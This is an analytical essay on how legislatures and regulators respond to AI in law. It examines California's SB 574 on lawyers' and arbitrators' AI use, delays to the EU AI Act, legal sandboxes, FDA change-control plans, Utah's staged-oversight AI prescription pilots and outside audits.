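The earliest response came on May 30, 2023, when the Mata lawyers were still waiting for their hearing and had not yet been fined. Judge Brantley Starr of Texas began requiring every lawyer in his court to certify either that no generative AI had drafted the filing or that a person had checked the result against a traditional legal source. A week later, Judge Michael Baylson of Pennsylvania ordered lawyers to disclose any use of "artificial intelligence", a term that, read literally, covered the search engines in ordinary legal databases. A judge can write such an order in an afternoon and correct it the next day, but it applies only to people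 who appear before that judge.

New York's Part 161, the court rule adopted in March 2026, covers the whole state court system. But it offers judges a model rule on AI-assisted filings, so lawyers may still face different requirements in different courtrooms. The state legislature is further behind. Dechert's *Scrutiny Of AI At The Bar* (2026) reports that a bill requiring appellants to disclose AI use in their briefs and certify that a human checked them was still pending in November.

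Most of these responses require a person to check what the AI wrote. This duty remains useful because newer models still invent some cases. But lawyers now also use agents that act on their own, which SB 574 does not mention.

### How a housing bill became an AI law

SB 574 was a housing bill, unrelated to AI, when Senator Tom Umberg introduced it in February 2025. *APA Full Bill List as of May 2* (2025), a list of bills affecting members of the city planners' association APA California, lists it under the title "Streamlined housing approvals". The bill would have given developers of small single-family homes a faster way to get a permit.

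On January 5, 2026, Umberg replaced the bill's whole text with rules on AI for lawyers and arbitrators, a manoeuvre known in California as "gut and amend". According to the action history in LegiScan's *CA SB574* (2026), the bill left the housing committee the same day. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 on January 29. Counting from the bill's first filing therefore adds more than ten months in which it had no AI text.

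According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026), the bill's January text borrowed from two existing sources. One was Standard 10.80, a set of recommendations for California judges who use generative AI. The other was *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 ruling in which a state appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief full of quotations that ChatGPT had made up. The court wrote that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer had not "personally read and verified", and the bill repeated that phrase.

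The state Assembly then rewrote the bill. The Daily Journal's *AI ethics bill for courts moves ahead in Assembly committee* reports that June amendments would have made judges disclose whether they, or anyone who helped research or draft a ruling, had relied on generative AI. This requirement stayed in the bill for about ten days. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) describes the replacement legislators agreed on at the start of July, under which the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, would review Standard 10.80 every two years.

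The final law is weaker still. It requires the Judicial Council to "publicly revisit" the standard and revise it as necessary, but it sets no interval or deadline, so a single review in 2035 would arguably satisfy it.

ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification* describes the other changes to the bill. The ban on delegating the practice of law to AI, the most disputed sentence in the bill, was added only in July, along with a duty to tell the court about AI use, so legislators had about two months to consider it. On August 13 another committee removed the duties to avoid unlawful discrimination and to delete biased or harmful AI content. One Assembly member had called the deletion duty "a little nebulous". The committee also struck the word "read" from "personally read and verified".

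The Assembly passed the bill 75 to 0 on August 31, the Senate agreed to the changes 39 to 0 the same day, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30.

Umberg told the July hearing that the bill "just adds transparency to the use of artificial intelligence." It requires lawyers to tell judges when they use AI, but not the reverse. Standard 10.80 recommends only that judges consider disclosing their use of AI in content for the public. Some judges in Los Angeles have a tool that drafts tentative rulings. A lawyer there will have to disclose using AI on her motion, but may never learn whether the judge used it on the ruling.

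The committee analysis from July 2026 explains the technology through GPT-4, which OpenAI had released more than three years earlier. It describes the model as calculating one word or symbol at a time without understanding the text, citing a newspaper article from March 2023. The analysis also covers later developments, including the Los Angeles pilot and 1,641 legal decisions involving hallucinations. Its conclusion that AI shouldn't practise law unsupervised doesn't depend on which model it describes. But a legislator who relied on its explanation of the technology would have pictured a chatbot that writes bad briefs and overlooked agents that can also send them.

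### What lawyers and arbitrators must do from January

The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) reproduces in full, bans lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI. It also sets three duties for lawyers who use AI to assist them.

The first duty is confidentiality. A lawyer may not enter confidential, personal or other nonpublic information into a system unless access is limited to her and to people she has authorised who also have a duty to protect it. An earlier version banned "public" AI systems. The final test is better because it depends on who can see the information, whatever the supplier calls its product. It is also demanding, because it protects even the addresses and phone numbers of parties and witnesses. A lawyer who pastes the other side's address into an ordinary chatbot may break the law even if she never mentions her client.

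The wording fits AI agents less well. If an agent with access to the firm's files opens a medical report on its own, a court would have to decide whether the lawyer "entered" it. She probably did, by giving the agent access, but a statute written in 2026 could have settled the question.

She must also take reasonable steps to verify AI output and correct any errors. This duty applies to advice and contracts as well as court papers, so it includes work that no judge or opponent will check. The law doesn't define "reasonable steps".

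The third duty is to disclose the use of AI to the court "for all documents submitted to the court". An article on Mondaq (2026) explains that this phrase has at least two meanings. A lawyer might have to disclose only for the documents that AI helped to prepare. Read literally, the duty might cover everything she files if she uses AI anywhere in her practice. The article recommends disclosure document by document, which is the sensible reading. Since most lawyers now use AI, the literal reading would put the same notice on most filings, and judges would learn almost nothing from it. The law also doesn't specify how much AI involvement requires disclosure, so a lawyer who asked a chatbot to shorten one paragraph can't be sure whether to mention it.

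A separate rule bars court papers from containing any citation, whether or not AI supplied it, that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally verified". The article on Mondaq concludes that a lawyer can still delegate the research but can't rely solely on someone else's check. Farella Braun + Martel, a California law firm, had warned in May that such a rule could make legal services more expensive, according to ComplexDiscovery. If a brief has 60 citations that take eight minutes each to check, having the partner who signs it check them, at $300 an hour more than a junior, would cost the client an extra $2,400.

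Without the word "read", a lawyer might verify a citation more quickly by confirming that the case exists and contains the quotation. That check would miss many misdescribed cases. The *Noland* ruling still contains the stricter wording, and the Ninth Circuit requires lawyers to read what they cite, so a lawyer who does only what the statute requires could still be in trouble with a court.

The citation rule is part of California's equivalent of Rule 11, so violations now carry the sanctions that already existed there. Unlike the federal rule, California's version gives a filer 21 days to withdraw or correct a paper even when the judge raised the problem. A lawyer caught citing a fake case can therefore often avoid sanctions by withdrawing the paper, unless the court uses some other power. The citation rule also mentions only attorneys, so it presumably doesn't cover people representing themselves,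 who account for most of the US entries in Charlotin's database.

Under California Senate Bill 574, arbitrators may not delegate "any part" of their decision-making to generative AI. Before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record, they must disclose it to the parties and, where practical, let the parties comment. The American Arbitration Association, which offers an AI arbitrator for some construction disputes, opposed the bill. According to Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026), the January text would bar that product from arbitrations based in California.

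The August amendments removed several related restrictions, including one on using AI in place of the arbitrator's independent analysis, but the main ban remains, with no exception for parties who agree to use AI. Someone will eventually have to decide whether a human arbitrator who approves an AI draft unchanged has delegated part of the decision. The statute also sets no penalty and doesn't specify what happens to the award.

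### What counts as delegating?

The law doesn't define "delegate" or "the practice of law". Fraser (2026), in *California SB 574*, argues that the ban could therefore cover much ordinary work, because it forbids all delegation, even where the professional rules would allow it under supervision. Fraser is a trusts and estates lawyer who belongs to a group that promotes legal AI.

Suppose a tenant's lawyer asks an AI tool which form to file in response to an eviction claim. California law may treat choosing the form as legal practice, even though it sounds clerical. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that the seller of a bankruptcy website had practised law without a licence, partly because the software made customised suggestions about how to complete court filings. If the software's choice of form was legal practice then, a lawyer who lets AI choose has arguably delegated legal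 practice. That would be a silly result when she can confirm the answer in a minute. It is more reasonable to treat the AI's answer as a suggestion and her confirmation as the decision.

Suppose a company is buying another one, and AI reads the seller's 5,000 contracts. Lawyers read the 250 that it flags as unusual. No person reads the other 4,750, yet somebody or something has concluded that they contain nothing the buyer should worry about. In an earlier commentary on Mondaq (2026), the author identifies this kind of review as work that the ban might cover, but doubts that legislators meant to stop it.

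ABA Formal Opinion 512 would allow the review if the lawyer had first tested the tool on a sample. SB 574 would probably allow it too, provided she also chose what to look for and read some of the contracts the tool passed. She would then have exercised judgment over the review, though not over each contract. A court could disagree, and a firm would find out only after doing the work.

Finally, suppose AI drafts a letter advising a client to accept a settlement, and the lawyer reads it for two minutes and sends it. Giving advice is the clearest example of practising law. If she knew the file and agreed with the letter, she used AI to assist her, but if she only skimmed it, she delegated the advice. The client receives the same letter either way, so only the lawyer can tell which happened, unless the letter contains obvious mistakes, as the Quebec arbitrator's award did.

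The milder reading of the ban is probably correct. The same section sets out duties for lawyers who use AI "to assist in the practice of law", and those duties would make little sense if the ban already covered all such use. Arnold & Porter's *California’s New AI Law* (2026) also concludes that AI may help with research, drafting and document review as long as the legal judgment remains the lawyer's. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) expects the ban to do little to stop lawyers from using AI.

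On that reading, though, the ban adds hardly anything, because a lawyer who sends out AI advice without reviewing it already breaches her duty of competence. It may mainly lead cautious firms to give up useful, lawful tools to avoid becoming the test case.

### Did California need the law?

Wayne Stacy of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology called SB 574 largely "duplicative" of existing ethics rules. Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* counters that court rules and ethics opinions vary by judge and state and lack a statute's uniformity and enforceability.

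Stacy is mostly right. California lawyers already had to be competent, protect their clients' secrets and be honest with courts, and the appeals court in *Noland* had fined a lawyer without an AI statute. Holland & Hart's point about enforceability is therefore weak. Its point about uniformity is better, but a state law can't make practice uniform in federal courts or other states. ComplexDiscovery notes that it is unclear from the text whether a California lawyer must also make the new disclosure in a federal court that has its own AI order. It also warns that California may end up with a statute, a comment on the conduct rules and a guidance document that describe overlapping duties in slightly different words.

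The law adds two fairly small requirements, a personal check of every citation and disclosure to courts. WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators Use* (2026) emphasises that the citation check applies even to a paper prepared without AI. This is sensible because a judge who finds a false citation no longer has to ask where it came from.

Fraser raises a separate question about who should make such rules. In California, the courts admit lawyers and the state's Supreme Court issues their conduct rules, so a statute on how lawyers use AI may intrude on the courts' authority. This objection seems unlikely to invalidate the whole law, since the legislature has long regulated lawyers through the State Bar Act, but it is a reason to ask whether the courts would have done the job better. In August 2025 the California Supreme Court asked the State Bar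 to consider adding its AI guidance to the conduct rules, and by spring 2026 the Bar had proposed amendments. A court can also revise its own rules without waiting for the next legislative session.

### The EU started early and still finished late

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal, like the final Act, based the high-risk duties on a system's intended purpose. This works for a product that does one thing, but a model that can write a judgment, a recipe or a computer program has no single purpose. The proposal had no rules for the developer of such a model.

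EU legislators had to add rules for general-purpose AI while the AI Act was already under negotiation. The member states' governments included it in their joint position in December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared. The European Parliament adopted its own version on June 14, 2023, eight days before the Mata sanctions. That November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the underlying models and preferred codes of conduct. Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

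Legislators added the duties for developers of general-purpose models late, but these duties were the first to apply, in August 2025, about 32 months after ChatGPT's release. The main duties for high-risk systems, which had been in the proposal from the start, were due to apply in August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744, the amending law of July 2026, moved them to December 2027. If that date holds, they will apply more than six and a half years after they were proposed.

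The official reason for the postponement was missing technical standards. The Act states its requirements in general terms, such as that people must be able to oversee a system effectively. Standards are supposed to turn these requirements into specifications that a supplier can build to and an assessor can test against. For example, the supplier of the small claims tool that drafts judgments has to decide how to warn judges about automation bias and what evidence would show that the warning works. Without an official standard, it has to guess, and may have to redesign the tool when the standard arrives.

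In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these documents by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and all but one of the documents were still missing in October 2026. The standards bodies work by consensus among national delegations and company experts, and they had started before legislators settled the text of the law.

A missing standard makes compliance harder but not impossible. Following standards is voluntary, so a supplier could have shown by other means that people can oversee its tool. The EU could have let the duties apply on time and been lenient about honest mistakes in the first year. Postponement spares suppliers some wasted work, but people whose cases, job applications or benefits depend on these systems go without the protection for 16 more months. It also disadvantages companies that spent money to be ready in August 2026.

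### Is the speed of AI to blame?

In these two cases, the longest delays affected rules about the parts of AI that change slowest. This suggests that the pacing problem, the usual explanation for late laws, is not the main one here, because it should most delay rules about the parts that change fastest.

SB 574 mainly concerns fake citations, a problem that barely changed between 2023 and 2026. About 30 of the 42 months between the Mata sanctions and the law's first day passed before anyone added provisions on AI to the bill. The legislature and governor then took almost nine months, including 20 weeks when the bill sat in the Assembly before any committee received it. The remaining three months are the wait until January 1. Legislators never had to start again because the technology had changed.

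The EU's rules for general-purpose models, the fastest-moving part of the field, arrived before its rules for older kinds of system.

The length of the delay also depends on the starting point. California produced a draft less than four months after *Noland* (September 2025) and will have put a law into force less than 16 months after it. Legislators seem to react much faster to a scandal in their own state than to one in New York.

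The pace of AI development better explains why a law is out of date when it arrives. It explains why the EU rewrote its proposal in 2022 and 2023, and why SB 574 leaves out agents, although California's State Bar had published guidance on them in May. It may also have slowed the EU's standards, since the committees had to write them for a law whose scope was growing.

Lack of expertise is another common explanation. The account of GPT-4 in the committee analysis supports it a little, but the legislators understood hallucinations well enough to write a rule about them. The worst technical mistake in SB 574 is an outdated cross-reference, unrelated to AI. California's sanctions law used to protect clients from fines for their lawyers' baseless legal arguments, and it identified those arguments by paragraph number. SB 574 gave that number to the new citation rule and, almost certainly by accident,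 did not update the cross-reference. Read literally, the law now protects clients from fines for unverified citations but lets courts fine them for their lawyers' baseless arguments.

ComplexDiscovery pointed out the mistake in late August, days before the final vote, but the deadline for floor amendments had passed on August 21. A correction enacted through the ordinary process in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Until then, courts will have to decide whether to follow the law's wording or what legislators obviously intended.

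Lobbying explains more of the delay in Europe than in California. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, signed a letter asking for a two-year pause in the AI Act. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed the postponement. It's hard to know how much the letter mattered, because the standards were late and that gave companies that wanted a delay a credible reason to ask for one. In California, SB 574 had little organised opposition. The July analysis lists only the American Arbitration Association as opposed, and the ban it objected to mostly survived.

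Disagreement among politicians doesn't explain the timing of SB 574 either, since no member of either house voted against it on the floor. Disagreement matters much more when a bill would cost large companies money. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of the most expensive AI models. Several AI companies opposed it. Newsom vetoed it and signed a narrower replacement a year later.

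Legislatures are able to pass laws on AI. US state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, and almost 150 of them, about one in eight, became law. Many of the rest were probably duplicates or never had much support. The bills covered subjects as different as fake political videos and health insurance, so these figures don't measure how fast states respond to any one problem. But states that passed almost 150 AI laws in a year could presumably have passed one about citations before 2026 if they had thought it urgent.

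Courts and legislators probably didn't think new rules were urgent. The Fifth Circuit dropped its proposed AI certificate in 2024 because it considered the existing rules sufficient, and legislators had even less reason to hurry while courts were already fining lawyers. Deliberate waiting and a lack of urgency explain the delay in regulating lawyers' use of AI better than the speed of the technology does.

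### When is it reasonable to wait?

In March 2023 the UK government chose to delay AI legislation and rely on existing regulators and general principles, arguing that new laws could hold back innovation. A new government promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, but the country still has no general AI statute. Parliament's human rights committee examined AI regulation in a 2026 report. Under existing law, English judges have referred lawyers to their regulators over fake cases, and the solicitors' regulator has authorised a law firm that works through AI.

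This is good evidence that general rules age better than specific ones. Rule 11 dates from 1938 and applied to ChatGPT from the day lawyers started using it. A statute written in the summer of 2023 might have followed Baylson and required disclosure of all "artificial intelligence", or banned chatbots from legal research when they could not yet look up a case. Lawyers would then have had to follow that text until the legislature amended it. The cross-reference in SB 574 is a small example of how a statute can lock in a mistake even after three years of waiting.

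The Collingridge dilemma weakens the argument for waiting, because by the time legislators know enough to write a good rule, changing course may be too difficult. How much this matters depends on what people would have to give up. Lawyers can start checking citations at any time, so a late statute on the subject does little harm. A court that has rebuilt its work around AI drafts, with fewer clerks and higher targets for each judge, would find it much harder to go back, as would a benefits office that has let its experienced staff go.

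Waiting also works only if a general rule already protects people. Lawyers have been subject to one for decades, and courts applied it within weeks of the first fake cases. No comparable rule requires judges to tell the parties when AI drafted a ruling. A clause before California's legislators in June 2026 would have required this, but they replaced it with a review that has no deadline.

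## Which kinds of rule can keep up with changing systems?

A rule keeps up best when the statute sets the duty and someone can change the details without a new statute. Governments can arrange this in several ways, all of which have drawbacks. People who must comply find it harder to plan, legislators lose some control, and the companies that know the technology best gain influence over the details.

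### Broad duties with standards or codes

A legislature can state the result it wants and leave the details to technical standards, as the EU AI Act does with its oversight duties. Experts can revise a standard without amending the Act, but so far nearly all the standards are late.

Codes of practice can be quicker. The EU published a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models in July 2025, about ten weeks late but before the developers' legal duties began to apply. Independent experts wrote it in roughly nine months, with comments from around a thousand participants. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while Meta refused. Developers that don't sign must still obey the AI Act and show by other means that they do. The signatures show that most large developers could accept the code, but they are weaker evidence that it makes their models safer.

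Standards also tend to favour whatever is easy to check. For example, a standard might let suppliers address automation bias by displaying a warning, and a tool could meet it even if users ignored the warning. In the 2026 English case Cork v Smith, a junior lawyer at the firm Pinsent Masons gave a court inaccurate material that an AI tool had generated. The legal journalist Joanna Goodman reports that in the chat transcript, which was available to the judge, the tool repeatedly reminded the user to check citations against authoritative sources.

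A broad duty without detail leaves people unsure what it requires. Colorado's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that legislators passed the act in May 2024 but then delayed it until at least June 2026, so for two years no company had to work out what reasonable care meant.

California's SB 574 leaves a similar gap because it requires "reasonable steps" to verify AI output without defining them. The State Bar could publish a yearly description of reasonable steps for common tasks, such as how many contracts to read before relying on a tool's summaries. If the law presumed that lawyers who followed the current description had complied, they would know what was expected of them. Some lawyers would then do only what the description listed, so each one should expire when the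 next is due.

### Lists and thresholds that a regulator can change

The AI Act lets the European Commission add uses to the high-risk list without new legislation. A new use must belong to an area already on the list, such as employment or the administration of justice, and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change, normally within three months. The Commission might be able to add some of the tools lawyers use for their clients, but it couldn't add a new area, such as accountancy.

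The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, which gives its developer extra duties. A numerical threshold like this is easy to check and update. But Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, argue that technical properties such as model size and computing power are often poor proxies for harm, because one model can write children's stories, legal documents and software. If a new method produced an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing, that model could fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to include it would also catch older, weaker models.

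Wang and Barocas recommend regulating the uses of AI and their effects, and using technical measures sparingly. This is good advice for legal work, because losing a case over an invented precedent harms a client just as much when the model is small.

Utah offers an example of a list that changes quickly. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs agreements that let companies test AI services for a limited time despite certain state rules. One company, Doctronic, uses AI to renew doctors' prescriptions, and its agreement lists the drugs it may renew. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* records that two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, have come off that list.

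The office also changed the condition for reducing human review. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total but now needs 250 in each group of drugs. The new condition is better, since 240 renewals of blood pressure pills provide little evidence about antidepressants. A legislature would have struggled to make such a small correction during a one-year pilot.

A regulator may also leave its power unused, or use it more broadly than legislators intended. In 2024, US federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, so Congress would be wise to grant any such power explicitly.

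### Review dates and expiry clauses

A review date makes officials reconsider a rule, while an expiry clause ends the rule unless somebody renews it. Utah's 2024 AI statute was due to expire in May 2025. As intended, the deadline made legislators reconsider the new law, and they extended it to 2027 and revised its disclosure duties. By contrast, SB 574 requires a review of California's standard for judges but sets no date for it.

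Utah's pilots expire too, after 12 months. The 2024 statute allowed a single extension of another 12 months. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) allows two, so a temporary permission can now last three years. The second extension may be reasonable, because a year is a short time to collect evidence. But expiry clauses usually weaken this way, because each renewal seems easier to justify than ending the pilot.

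Permissions should expire, but protections should stay in force and be reviewed by a firm deadline. When permission for a pilot program expires, the ordinary rule applies again, so the public stays protected even if officials do nothing. If California's duty to verify citations expired because legislators were busy with the budget, clients would lose a protection that nobody had decided to remove. An event could also trigger the review of a protection, such as the first time an AI agent files a court document without a lawyer's approval.

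### Sandboxes for legal services

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a service under supervision with some rules relaxed for a limited time. Utah's Supreme Court opened one for legal services in 2020, and Arizona changed its rules soon afterwards. Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025) explains that Arizona removed its restrictions on who may own law firms and share fees with lawyers, while Utah gives approved companies what amount to waivers of both its ownership rules and its ban on practising law without a licence. Software that gives legal advice could therefore get permission in Utah's sandbox, but Arizona's ownership reform doesn't exempt it from the ban on unlicensed practice.

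The early results from Utah were good. The *Utah Sandbox Evaluation* by IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver, counts 14 complaints in more than 76,000 services by January 2024. Nine of them involved a defined type of consumer harm, about one for every 8,400 services. Three quality audits found no material harm.

The true rate of harm is probably higher, because a person who gets bad legal advice often doesn't know it. If only one harmed person in 50 complained, the rate would be about one in 170. The audits help because they don't depend on complaints, but three audits of one group of companies aren't enough to establish the true rate.

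Stanford Law School's *Legal Innovation After Reform* reports that Utah then cut its sandbox from 39 companies in 2022 to 11, while Arizona's programme grew from 19 to 136. Many of the companies that lost their places in Utah had wanted only a change of ownership rules, according to LawNext's *Five Years After Reform, Stanford Study Offers Comprehensive Look at Legal Innovation* (2025). Arizona's permanent reform offers investors more certainty than a sandbox, where a company can lose its permission when the regulator's priorities change.

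But growth doesn't necessarily improve access to justice. In Arizona, 64% of the approved entities are traditional law firms that adapted their structure. According to the Stanford study, private equity ownership is rising and work is concentrated in personal injury. Investors seem to have gone where fees were already high, which does little to help tenants facing eviction.

The UK government chose legal services as the first sector for its Advisory AI Growth Lab. Applications opened on August 3, 2026 (*Advisory AI Growth Lab*, 2026). Four regulators take part, including the Solicitors Regulation Authority and the data protection regulator. In *Legal innovation to be supercharged by new AI growth project*, the government suggests testing tools that read the documents for a house sale and flag legal problems for a property lawyer to review.

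Although the government calls the lab a sandbox, the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *AI Growth Lab* explains that legal requirements stay the same and that taking part doesn't count as approval. The lab offers coordinated advice, much like the support that a government-backed unit began offering legal technology startups in 2020. That may be enough for many firms, since the regulator authorised Garfield.Law under the existing rules. But a company whose product would break a statute still has to wait for Parliament to change it. The lab is too new to have results.

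### When the product changes after approval

Approval normally applies to the version the regulator examined. If every new version needed fresh approval, companies would either stop improving their products or release improvements months late. But the original approval would soon mean very little if new versions never needed it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some changes to medical devices through predetermined change control plans. In a plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each change must pass, and the risks and benefits. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the maker can release changes that fit it without applying again. An early example, from February 2020, is heart ultrasound software that uses AI to guide the person taking the images. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for such plans in 2022. There seems to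 be little public evidence on whether devices with plans are safer or less safe than others.

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) reproduces the definition, which covers any change that the original assessment did not foresee or plan and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

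Suppose a court buys a research tool that suggests precedents from the facts of a case, which is probably a high-risk use, and the seller then wants to replace the underlying model. The table compares what would happen under the AI Act and under an FDA-style system.

| The new model | FDA-style plan | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Was in the plan and passes the agreed tests | The seller can release it | Not a substantial modification |
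| Was in the plan but fails a test | The seller can't release it under the plan | A new assessment if compliance is affected |
| Was not in the plan but does the same job | New approval if the change could significantly affect safety or performance | A new assessment if compliance is affected |
| Also drafts rulings | New approval | A new assessment, because the purpose has changed |

The outcomes look similar, but the FDA reads and approves the plan before the product changes, whereas under the AI Act the supplier of a court tool normally carries out the assessment itself. The supplier therefore decides what counts as planned and whether the new model affects compliance, and it has an obvious reason to conclude that the model doesn't.

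The FDA's approach is better for this case, provided the plan is specific. A plan that said only "we may use a better model" would allow almost any change. A useful plan might require the seller to test the new model on a fixed set of research questions, producing 500 citations, and to release it only if no more than ten are fabricated. At the rates that Liu and colleagues measured, GPT-4o would fabricate about 6 of 500 citations and GPT-5.1 about 33, so the test would easily have distinguished them. The plan should also limit how many relevant precedents the model can miss, because a new model could fabricate fewer cases but miss more real ones.

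An ordinary lawyer's research tool falls under neither system. But the lawyer can ask the seller for its test plan, and a bar association could publish a template for sellers to adopt. The seller would have to use a fixed version of the AI model, or its supplier could change the model before anyone had run the tests.

### Oversight that loosens on evidence

A rule can also start strict and relax as the system proves reliable. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes creams and gels for acne without a doctor writing the prescription. Review in the pilot decreases over time, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set stricter conditions for another pilot, in which the company Legion uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions.

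| Stage | Nolla: new acne prescriptions | Legion: psychiatric renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians approve each prescription first | First 100 patients | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement |
| Physicians review each one afterwards | Next 400 patients, every week | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement |
| Physicians check a sample | At least 10%, every month | A random sample, every month |

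Utah's general rules for such pilots let an acne pilot move to the next stage only if physicians agree with at least 95% of the AI's decisions and the system never misses a "hard stop". A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy or severe acne, for which the system must send the patient to a person. A serious failure returns the system to full review. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser calls the first hundred patients "really critically important" and adds that the company had already tested more than 10,000 cases.

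A system that makes no mistakes on 100 patients could still have an error rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. If it makes a mistake in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in 100 is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 3%. After 500 cases without a mistake, the limit falls to about 0.6%. Rare harm is even harder to find, since a mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has only a 10% chance of appearing among the first 100.

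The system in the pilot would still meet the 95% standard if physicians disagreed with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, even though the true rate of disagreement could then plausibly be about 10%. That is a sensible risk for acne cream, where the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but the same standard would be a poor one for heart medicine.

Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the first physician agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, the share supported by at least one physician rose to 97%. Reviewing only the disputed cases can raise the figure but not lower it, because nobody rechecks the cases where the first physician may have agreed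 too easily.

According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If that rate is around 91%, even a perfect system would miss a 98% agreement standard unless the reviewers deferred to it. A very strict target can therefore reward automation bias. It would be fairer to first measure how often physicians agree with each other, and to have each one decide before seeing the AI's answer.

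The final stage also has a weakness, because it checks a fixed percentage of prescriptions. If Nolla issues 100 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample is ten prescriptions. If an update raised the error rate to 3%, that sample would contain at least one mistake only 26% of the time. With 2,000 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample would almost certainly contain one. A minimum number of checks would work better for a small service.

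A physician's name stays on each prescription at every stage, but at the last stage up to nine in ten will go out without that physician having seen them. Utah reduces the unfairness by requiring companies to insure against harm the AI causes or cover it themselves, but the physician could still end up in a "moral crumple zone," blamed for errors they had little control over.

### How could a court or bar copy it?

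Utah's courts may already have the power to run a pilot, because the 2026 amendments let "governmental entities" sign these agreements and define the term to include the judiciary. The state's AI office must audit each pilot and can end it at any time.

A good first task for the AI would be checking whether requests for default judgment are missing documents. A clerk would check the first 300 requests without seeing the AI's answers. If the AI made no serious errors, its rate of serious errors would probably be below 1%. The court should count separately for each kind of case, as Utah now does for groups of drugs, because a tool that handles credit card debts well may do badly on evictions. The AI would have to stop processing a request if there were signs that the defendant had tried to respond.

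In the second stage, the AI's result would go ahead and a clerk would review it within a week. The court should delay enforcement until that review is over, because a defendant may find it hard to recover money that a creditor has already taken from her wages, whereas an acne patient can stop using a cream. Later, the court could check at least 100 requests a month and return to full checking whenever the supplier changes the model or the legislature changes the requirements. A judge would still decide whether to grant each judgment.

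A bar association could do the same for AI agents that send engagement letters, but it would soon run short of cases. A firm that sends 30 letters a month needs ten months to reach 300, and the supplier may well replace the model in that time. The bar could pool results from many firms that use the same version. A small court would also have to pool its cases with those of other courts.

Some duties can't be relaxed in this way, however good the evidence becomes. SB 574 requires a responsible attorney to verify every citation personally, so a California lawyer would have to keep checking even if a tool had produced a million correct citations. The requirement is reasonable for now, but the statute has no mechanism for changing it.

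### Outside auditors

Staged oversight depends on honest figures, which usually come from the company itself. Doctronic's own physicians supplied its early results. Utah has since begun an independent review of those results, and Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the October pilots came with outside evaluators. Independent firms and academic health organisations review decision logs for the state, with patients' names removed, and try to make the systems' safeguards fail.

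Reuters reported on December 3 that six large AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors should arrive a month before the standards. Auditors need time to learn how a company works, but their first reports won't mean much until everyone knows what a company has to do to pass.

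A lawyer will learn very little about her own tools from these audits. An auditor might confirm that OpenAI has a well-run safety team without learning whether a contract tool built on its model overlooks termination clauses. Wang and Barocas point out that generative models are hard to evaluate because they have no single task, and their performance depends on how each product uses them. An audit for lawyers would have to test the finished product on legal work.

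Requiring an audit doesn't guarantee that one happens. New York City has required yearly independent bias audits of some AI hiring tools since 2023. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers have discretion over whether the law covers their tools, so an outsider can't tell which of the others broke it.

An auditor may be too lenient if the company being audited chooses and pays them. In Utah's acne pilot, a physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board will oversee the reviews. This arrangement is better, and it could work for legal tools if a bar association chose the auditor and suppliers shared the cost.

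### Can lawmakers use AI to catch up?

Some lawmakers already use AI to write laws. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters, and its sponsor told his colleagues only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced plans to use AI to write and revise laws, and said it expected this to make the process 70% faster.

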